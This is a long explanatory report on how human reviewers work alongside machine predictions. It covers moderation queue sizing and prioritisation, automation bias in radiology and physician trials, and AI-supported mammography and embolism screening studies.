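Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95% makes the time from referral to decision four times as long. Reviewers cannot use idle time to work on posts that have not yet arrived, so a burst of posts stays in the queue until someone has time to spare. A reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour at 80% utilisation and only three at 95%. A team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a lone reviewer, because one slow case does not hold up all the others, but its waits also rise steeply as utilisation nears 100%.

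The 139 reviewers in the first table would be busy 99.9% of the time. To lower that to 90%, the platform would need 155 reviewers, and more still if posts arrived mostly in the evening while reviewers worked mostly in the morning.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built for questions that cannot be answered with such formulas. The simulator replays past review jobs with their arrival times, review times and view counts, along with reviewers' shifts and skills. Staff then change the number of reviewers or the order of the queue, for example, and run the same period again. Testing these changes on the real system would be harder because Facebook cannot easily reverse a round of hiring, and an experiment on one queue affects the others that share its reviewers.

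One simulation moved a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas. This increased their workload by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours out of 1,660 available, and raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. As a result, the average time to a decision became seven times longer, rising from 189 to 1,343 seconds. The simple formula would have predicted nine times longer, which is reasonably close for a model that assumes a single reviewer.

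### When to add a post to the queue

Reviews are less useful when they are delayed. If a post gets most of its views on the first day, a reviewer who removes it on the second prevents little harm. A woman whose mammogram waits for a radiologist gets her diagnosis later, and a car buyer may sign with another lender before a slow one decides.

Lykouris and Weng build this into a model with three decisions:

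1. Classification: the machine keeps or removes each new post immediately.
2. Admission: it decides whether to refer the post as well.
3. Scheduling: when a reviewer becomes free, it picks the next post from the queue.

Because classifying a post and admitting it for human review are separate decisions, a platform can take down a likely violation and still ask a reviewer to check it. Until the reviewer does, the machine's decision stands and any harm from a mistake continues.

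The machine admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected loss per hour from leaving the machine's decision in place, ℓ is how many hours people will view the post, and Q is the number of posts already waiting with similar review times. The platform chooses β, and a higher β means more referrals and longer queues.

With the earlier costs of 4 for a missed violation and 1 for a wrong removal, now counted per hour, r is the smaller of 4x and 1 − x for a post with calibrated score x. If β × ℓ is 100, the referral band depends on the queue like this:

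| Posts waiting | Scores referred |
|---|---|
| 0 | All |
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| More than 80 | None |

The band narrows towards 0.2, the score at which keeping a post and removing it are expected to do equal harm. When the queue is empty, every post is sent for review, because the only drawback of a review in the model is the delay it causes to other posts. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so a real platform should start from a narrower band.

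Lykouris and Weng give an example of what happens without such a rule. One post arrives every period, and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. The best possible policy would avoid half the loss from letting the machine decide alone. If the machine refers every post, the queue grows until reviewers are judging posts that nobody views any more, and at least two-thirds of that loss remains. Fixed thresholds are no safer, because there may be stretches when every incoming post falls inside the band, or none does. In a simulation with changing staff levels, the queue-based rule stayed close to the benchmark, while a policy that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue did much worse.

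Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the penalty for adding one more case to the queue. In their main experiments, a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts who are always right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If delay carried no penalty, the system should refer any question that the model has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. But the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds. With the penalty for waiting included, the cut-off is at most 69% even when the queue is empty, and it falls further as the backlog grows.

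### Reviews also teach the machine

Each review settles a case and provides a label for training the machine. If the machine selects which cases people review, it also determines its own training data, which is the selective-labels problem again.

In another of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in circulation longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm, and the text queue always takes priority. The machine starts with no information about videos and leaves them up by default. Because no reviewer ever sees a video, the machine never learns that most of them are harmful.

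Their remedy is a second queue for types of post that the machine cannot yet classify with confidence. This queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other. In a simulation, the machine soon learned that videos were mostly harmful, while a version without the second queue sent no videos for review in 100,000 periods.

Saketos and colleagues found a similar problem. If the model happens to get its first few questions at some confidence level right, a system that relies on its average accuracy will stop referring such questions and get no more labels to correct that average. Their method uses the low end of the plausible range for the model's accuracy, so the system keeps referring questions until it has enough evidence. This matters most when confidence is misleading. When one model gave the same answer to a medical exam question 20 times out of 20, it was right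 only 79% of the time. A rule that treated such agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method.

### What to review first

Platforms order their queues in several ways. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) report in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that LinkedIn has put the posts most likely to be violations first. This finds many violations per hour, but it puts a near-certain violation with ten viewers ahead of an uncertain one with a million.

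Ordering posts by expected harm corrects for this by multiplying the probability by a view count. Meta has used views from the most recent period, which misses posts that are about to go viral. Using predicted future views instead makes reviewers spend time on posts that might go viral but mostly don't.

Gocmen and colleagues illustrate both problems with a reviewer who can handle one post per period. Each period brings a video and a text post, which does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. Half the videos do 3 units in their first period and then nothing. The other half do 3 units and then 6 in each of the next four periods. The video ranks above the text post on both current harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10). A reviewer who follows either ranking therefore always takes the new video and never reviews a text post, which results in 10 units of harm per period.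 Average harm falls to 8 units per period if the reviewer waits to see which videos remain harmful, reviews those in their second period, and uses the remaining time for new text posts. Videos do 3 of those units in their first period. Text posts do the other 5, because half of them go unreviewed and each of those does 10.

Their practical version adds the latest views to predicted future views, caps the prediction, and multiplies the total by the probability of a violation. The cap keeps content with a small chance of a huge audience from dominating the queue. In simulations with the view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, this reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the two view-based rules, or matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. However, the violation probabilities were random numbers, so the simulations had no link between violations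 and popularity, though a real platform might well have one.

Ordering by uncertainty sends reviewers the posts whose classification is least certain. Those reviews are the most likely to change a decision, but the decision may not matter much. Suppose a possible spam post has a score of 0.5 and either mistake has a loss of 1. A perfect review reduces the expected loss by 0.5. Now suppose a possible death threat has a score of 0.1, with a loss of 50 for a miss and 1 for a wrong removal. The machine would remove it, at an expected loss of 0.9, so a perfect review reduces the expected loss by 0.9 even though the classification is much more certain.

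Ordering by waiting time is simple and, if there are enough reviewers, keeps any post from waiting forever. With too few reviewers, urgent posts wait behind trivial ones. Makhijani and colleagues tested a compromise that ranks posts by the probability that they need escalation plus a bonus for waiting time. A larger bonus meant fewer missed deadlines but slower decisions on the escalated posts, and QUEST let Facebook see this trade-off before choosing.

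Strict ranking can also leave whole queues unreviewed, because reviewers who always finish the top category first may never reach the bottom one. QUEST compared strict ranking with a split that reserved 40% of reviews for one category. Strict ranking prevented more harm per hour of work when reviewers were scarce, and the split did better with more reviewers.

### Reserving a random share

All these rules except waiting time depend on the machine's estimates, and even a first-come queue contains only cases that people or software have flagged. In the rare-event example, the machine clears about 9.9 million posts a day, including 500 violations. Users may report some of these violations, but to estimate the total, the platform has to send reviewers a random sample of cleared posts.

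Lykouris and Weng's extra queue cannot replace that sample, because it covers only types of post for which the machine's measured uncertainty is high. They also assume that the share of violations within each type stays the same. If spammers find a wording that the machine scores low with high confidence, the extra queue will not pick it up.

A plain random sample is inefficient, however. Only about one cleared post in 20,000 is a violation, so a platform that reviewed 2,500 of them a day at random would find a violation about once every eight days. It can do better by sampling more heavily among posts with higher scores or more views, as long as every post has some chance of being selected. A post that had a 1 in 100 chance then counts as 100 posts in the estimate.

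The sample of cleared posts also needs its own share of reviewers' time, for instance every twentieth review. These posts have low scores and little expected harm, so they would come last in the ordinary queue, and nobody would get to them on busy days.

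## What to show the reviewer, and when

A reviewer may see only the case, or the machine's prediction as well. The system can show the prediction before or after the reviewer forms a view. The prediction can be a probability, a category or a recommendation, with or without an explanation, and disagreeing with it can take one click or a long form. The best experiments with professionals come from medicine, so lenders and platforms have to guess how well the results apply to them.

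### Too much deference and too little

Reviewers can show automation bias, deferring to the machine too much, or neglect of advice, keeping their own answer when the machine's evidence should have changed it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that researchers had documented automation bias in aviation long before modern AI, and that technical, psychological and social factors all contribute to it. A better screen can therefore remove only part of the problem.

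The override rate does not show which mistake reviewers are making. Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right on 900 of them.

| Reviewer | Machine errors overridden (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | All overrides | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 15 | 905 |
| B | 80 | 150 | 230 | 830 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 90 | 930 |

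Reviewer A lets 90 of the machine's errors through, as someone with automation bias would. Reviewer B catches most of the errors but also rejects 150 correct answers. B therefore ends up with 170 wrong decisions, compared with 100 for the machine alone. Reviewer C is the only one who improves much on the machine.

Even these figures don't prove that A has automation bias, because A might have got the same cases wrong without the machine. To find out, the organisation can record A's judgement before showing the prediction. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the prediction suggests automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice suggests neglect. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable, since nobody knows at the time whether A or the prediction is right.

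### Whether to show the prediction at all

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists use a machine's predictions. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The predictions came from CheXpert, a program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists saw these predictions and, separately, whether they saw the clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which CheXpert never had. The reference answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

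The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists saw different patients under each of the four combinations. In the second, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier predictions. In the third, the other 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the machine's prediction and then again with it. The last two versions show how the same radiologist's answer to the same X-ray changes when the prediction appears.

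CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to its own but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the reference answer, so it gave them useful information that CheXpert lacked.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice helped when the machine was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the machine was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

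To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They worked in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with advice = b × machine's evidence + d × log odds without advice

The machine's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more common its score is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. If this evidence and the radiologist's own were independent, both should have a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the machine's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's.

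Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the machine gives a score that is nine times as common among patients who have the finding as among those who don't. The radiologist should raise that probability to 69% if both weights are 1, but raises it only to 34% with the estimated weights.

Neglect of this kind makes advice less useful but not harmful, because even a small step in the right direction is an improvement. The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the machine's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If 10% of patients have a finding and the machine gives one patient a 30% probability, someone who knows nothing else has reason to be suspicious, but a radiologist who has already noticed the same shadow and estimates 50% may have reason to lower that estimate. When the machine's probability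 was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although using both sources correctly would have lowered them. Amin and colleagues' theory of overlapping information predicts such losses, and here they occurred among practising experts.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide at each level of the machine's score. For most cases the best choice was the machine alone or a radiologist who could not see its prediction. An assisted radiologist was rarely the best choice, but would have been for many more patients if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, has proposed a similar rule. The machine would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure.

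The data behind this proposal come from professionals, but no radiologist in the experiment worked under such a rule. Reviewers who know the rule might also behave differently. If the screen hides only uncertain predictions, for example, they can infer that a missing prediction was uncertain.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzes the same experiment to find which radiologists gained from the machine's advice. It covers 15 findings, whereas the main results above cover two broad ones. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the machine and 90.61% with it. Gains were larger for less accurate radiologists, by 0.69 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy, and for those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, by 0.49 points per standard deviation. This is plausible, since people who make more errors have more to gain, and people who know how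 often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the machine. But the effects are small, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, so they are a weak basis for choosing who should get advice.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which machine-first and human-first assistance were the two most common arrangements.

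Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians a machine's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. Twenty-seven saw the machine's analysis first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers and then saw the machine's, with a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

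| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then machine | 82% |
| Machine first, then physician | 85% |
| Machine alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. But the machine was better than the unaided physicians, so anything that made them rely on it would tend to raise their scores. Because the trial contained no planted errors, it provides little evidence about which order is safer when the machine is wrong.

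An earlier trial with the same cases, published in 2024, was less encouraging. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among its 50 physicians, those with an ordinary language model scored 76% and those without one 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the collaborative design. Their physicians were also more used to such tools, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

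The order affected the machine too. In the physician-first group, participants pasted their own answers in along with the case. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the machine's list in 48% of the physician-first cases, compared with 3% when the machine went first. Instructing the machine to ignore the physician's answers did not always work. A second opinion produced this way partly repeats the first. The machine should finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer, and the software should hide the result until the reviewer has committed to a view.

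*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Both groups deferred more to the machine's advice when they saw it first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a written explanation came with the advice.

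So forcing a first judgement has support from professionals as a way to reduce deference, but less deference improves decisions only sometimes. For example, a forced first judgement might lead reviewers to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs, but also 5 more of every 100 correct ones. If both errors are equally harmful, it helps only when the machine is wrong on more than 20% of the cases they see. An error rate that high is plausible inside a referral band but unlikely across a whole screening programme. Forcing a first judgement also takes time. Among participants who followed the instructions, the physician-first group spent 723 seconds on a case and the machine-first group 631. A platform whose moderators slowed down by the same 15% would need about 15% more moderators.

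Reviewers can also receive advice while they are still gathering information. In a randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received suggestions during the consultation. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 105 of 140 assisted consultations (75%) and 78 of 120 unassisted ones (65%).

### A number, a category or a recommendation

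A recommendation such as "remove" combines the machine's estimate with a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier platform example, where a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong removal, a machine without reviewers should remove a post scored 0.3, even though the post is probably legitimate. A moderator who sees only "remove" may conclude that the machine rated the post a likely violation, and stop looking for evidence that it isn't one.

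A calibrated probability avoids that confusion, but reviewers can't tell whether 30% is high or low unless they know how common positive cases are. They also need to know what information the machine used. Otherwise they may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did, and even a correct probability can mislead them.

Categories are easier to read than exact scores and may be almost as useful. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw one of three levels were about as accurate as people who saw the exact score. The participants were members of the public doing a simple true-or-false task, though, and a lender that sets prices by risk may need finer distinctions.

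### Explanations

Xu and colleagues' dermatology study also compared ways of explaining a prediction. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists four displays: the prediction with only a confidence level, similar images from other cases, a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction, and a plain-language explanation written by a language model.

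Columbia DBMI reports that the written explanations had the largest effects on lay people. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the machine was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing rationale accompanied bad advice, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The lead author, Orson Xu, thinks experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. Xu adds in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

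An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes wrong advice easier to recognise. If it sounds equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong, it only increases trust. The kind of explanation may therefore matter a good deal. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better diagnosis with explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning. Before adopting any explanation, an organisation should check how often its reviewers accept right and wrong advice with and without it.

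### Deliberately wrong advice, and training to resist it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

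| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages include the three cases with sound advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three cases, the physicians' top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of them.

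The course evidently did not make them immune, though it may have helped. The trial cannot show whether it did, because there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group without access to the machine, so the trial cannot show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none. The result is hard to reconcile with the steadiness of the physicians in the dermatology study. Those physicians had a picture to check the advice against, which may have protected them, but this is a guess because the tasks and participants differed in so many ways.

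Experience of the machine's mistakes may not be enough either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The outcomes showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example X-rays with the machine's output, along with figures on its accuracy, but the radiologists still gave its evidence too little weight.

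Physicians did better with warnings attached to individual cases. In a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

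The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians in effect got extra opinions on the advice. That should work well for catching errors that an experimenter inserted into one model's output. But models that share training data may also share mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could make automation bias worse.

Showing people a machine's errors can also make them trust it too little. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya ignored many beneficial recommendations from a language model. They said its poor responses had made them lose confidence in it. Training should therefore teach reviewers which kinds of case the machine gets wrong, so that they don't distrust all of its advice equally.

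### How hard an override should be

Many systems could ask reviewers for a written reason only when they disagree. Suppose this halves the overrides, good and bad alike, of the three reviewers in the earlier table. It would help reviewers who neglect advice, such as B, whose correct decisions would rise from 830 to 865. But it would harm reviewers who use their own evidence properly, such as C, whose correct decisions would fall from 930 to 915.

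Reviewers might drop their least certain overrides first, in which case the form would work better than this calculation suggests. Or they might drop the ones most tedious to write up. None of these trials varied the effort that an override takes, so an organisation has to test this on its own staff. Where reviewers record a first judgement, the organisation could ask for a second look whenever that judgement differs from the machine's. It could require the same short reason whichever answer they finally choose, so that disagreeing with the machine takes no more effort than giving way to it.

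### Effort and skill

Reviewers may look less carefully once they expect the machine to do the work. The 227 radiologists showed little sign of this. They spent 4% longer on a case when they saw the predictions, and nobody had told them explicitly that the software was timing them. In the earlier trial of 50 physicians, those with a language model spent 519 seconds on a case and the others spent 565, a difference that could be due to chance. But an experiment that lasts an hour, or even a few sessions, gives people little time to become complacent.

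Longer use of AI could also erode reviewers' skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This was a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

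This observational study used existing records and did not randomly assign patients or periods. Detection may have been falling anyway, or may have varied with the season. The patients who were still examined without AI may also have differed from earlier patients. The association remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment could correct only for what the records contained.

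A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
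| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval reached 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a small decline. The AI had not raised the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection while it was on, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it was retrospective and included only six people.

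A hospital that is worried about its doctors losing skill can leave the machine off for a random share of examinations. The doctors then keep practising without help, and the hospital can track their unaided detection rate each month without the shift in patients that complicates the Polish comparison. The drawback is that doctors may miss something in those patients that the machine would have found.

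## Medical diagnosis: second reader, triage and autonomous report

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors diagnose comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Breast screening also has examples of most of the six designs, from a machine that advises radiologists to one that clears women on its own.

### From two readers to one reader and a score

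In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and nearly all of their work goes into confirming that healthy women are healthy.

MASAI, the Swedish trial, gave about half of its 105,915 women this standard screening. For the rest, Transpara's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the program marked suspicious areas. The following rates per 1,000 women are calculated from the counts reported by Hernström and colleagues and by Gommers and colleagues.

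| Per 1,000 women | Two readers | One or two readers, with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Consensus meetings | 37 | 38 |
| Women recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed later | 1.76 | 1.55 |

With the machine, 1,000 women need 1,000 first readings. Second readings add about 72 for examinations that scored 10 and 7 for those without a score. Consensus meetings, with two radiologists at each, add another 76. The 44% saving comes from dropping the second reader for examinations that scored 1 to 9.

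The score also affected how radiologists looked at the images. Radiologists could see the score before they started, unlike the marks. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to bias them. Given the low-prevalence effect, a high score should make a radiologist less willing to dismiss a faint shadow, and a low score should prevent needless recalls.

Only 7.2% of the trial's examinations scored 10, although the maker had aimed for about 10%. Google's mammography program also behaved differently on new patients, and its thresholds needed recalibrating when 12 British sites ran it on current cases without acting on the output, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In a triage design, the number of second readings depends on the distribution of scores, so each programme has to check that distribution on its own patients.

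### What the Swedish trial found

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 82 with the machine and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if this interval excluded an increase of more than 20%. Its upper limit was an increase of 18%, so the procedure narrowly met that standard.

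The interval also includes 1, so the 12% fall could be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. ecancer reported that the machine "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the machine and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using the machine thus found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and they did 44% fewer readings.

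The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though, because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening and less from a fall in the number that surfaced later. Radiologists using the machine found 76 more cancers at screening (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared later. Even if the machine's group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431). Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra 76 would probably otherwise have come to light after the two years, or never.

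Finding a cancer years earlier can save a life, but overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, leads to needless treatment. The trial's evidence is mixed on how much of the increase in detection was overdiagnosis. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive. But 21 were of subtypes with a poorer prognosis, and there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. The next screening rounds should make this clearer, since real early detection would leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

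The 44% is also a reduction in the number of readings, and the hours spent reading probably fell by less. The Swedish procedure mostly removed second readings of low-scoring examinations, which are likely to be quick. In a German study, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on examinations that a machine had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

### What a person still did

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if no radiologist did. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. That would have required another group of women, for example one whose radiologists saw the score but no marks.

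The radiologists' decisions on high-scoring women suggest how much they contributed. Transpara labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If every woman with this label had been recalled automatically, about 400 women would have gone for further tests in addition to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled. Some of the 400 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but recalling them all would clearly have caused far more false alarms.

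Radiologists also recalled 169 women in the machine's group because of symptoms the women had reported. Transpara analysed only images.

Sixteen radiologists took part, and fourteen of them had more than five years' experience of screening. They used one make of mammography equipment and one version of Transpara, and screening ended in December 2022. A newer program might do better, and less experienced radiologists might be less willing to reject its marks, but the trial did not test either possibility.

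### When radiologists choose whether to use the machine

PRAIM, the German study, is more than four times as large. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Germany also requires two readers. The program, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the program showed an alert with the suspicious area marked so that the radiologist could reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

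The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to AI support. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. Some radiologists looked at the tags first, read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer, and then went back to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because that software had a better zoom and made it easier to share annotations at consensus conferences.

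As a result, the AI-supported group had a larger share of examinations tagged normal (59.4% against 53.3%). A simple comparison would understate how well the machine found cancer, because its group contained more women who were obviously healthy. The researchers therefore reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on the machine's tag and on which radiologists read the images.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported, raw | Without AI, raw | AI-supported, weighted | Without AI, weighted |
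|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubles the gain in detection. It also changes the recall rate with the machine from 16% higher than without it to slightly lower. These changes could be correct, since radiologists differ a lot in how many women they recall, and some used the viewer much more than others. The researchers also tested their method on a comparison where the true effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. But that estimate had a range from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The method also can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist glancing at an image before choosing the viewer.

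PRAIM supports the Swedish finding that detection rises, and shows it at more sites and on five makes of equipment. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the rise. More than half of the gain was in situ cancers, which went from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The study did not follow women long enough to count interval cancers. Stefan Bunk, one of its authors, is Vara's co-founder.

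### Five years of lung scans

Both screening studies measured what radiologists and a machine achieved together, whereas *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) measured how often they disagreed. It studied pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills more than 30% of patients if untreated. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in an American hospital system from 2012 to 2024. The machine was introduced at eight sites in stages from August 2019, and about 62,900 of the scans date from after its introduction.

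The machine classed each scan as showing a clot or not. It moved positive scans to the top of the queue with an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area, so the design was meant to include triage. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so the machine mostly served as an adviser.

| Share of scans | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found none |
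|---|---|---|
| Machine found a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Machine found none | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the machine's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The table suggests that this gap arises simply because clots are rare, whereas Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. The two kinds of disagreement are about equally common, but there are far fewer positive results, so disagreements make up a much larger share of them. The gap is nearly identical in the other direction, with the machine's result matching 85% of the radiologists' positive diagnoses and 98% of their negative ones, although the machine never had access to their opinions.

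In the first year after installation, radiologists rejected about 30% of the machine's positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They rejected 2–3% of negative results throughout.

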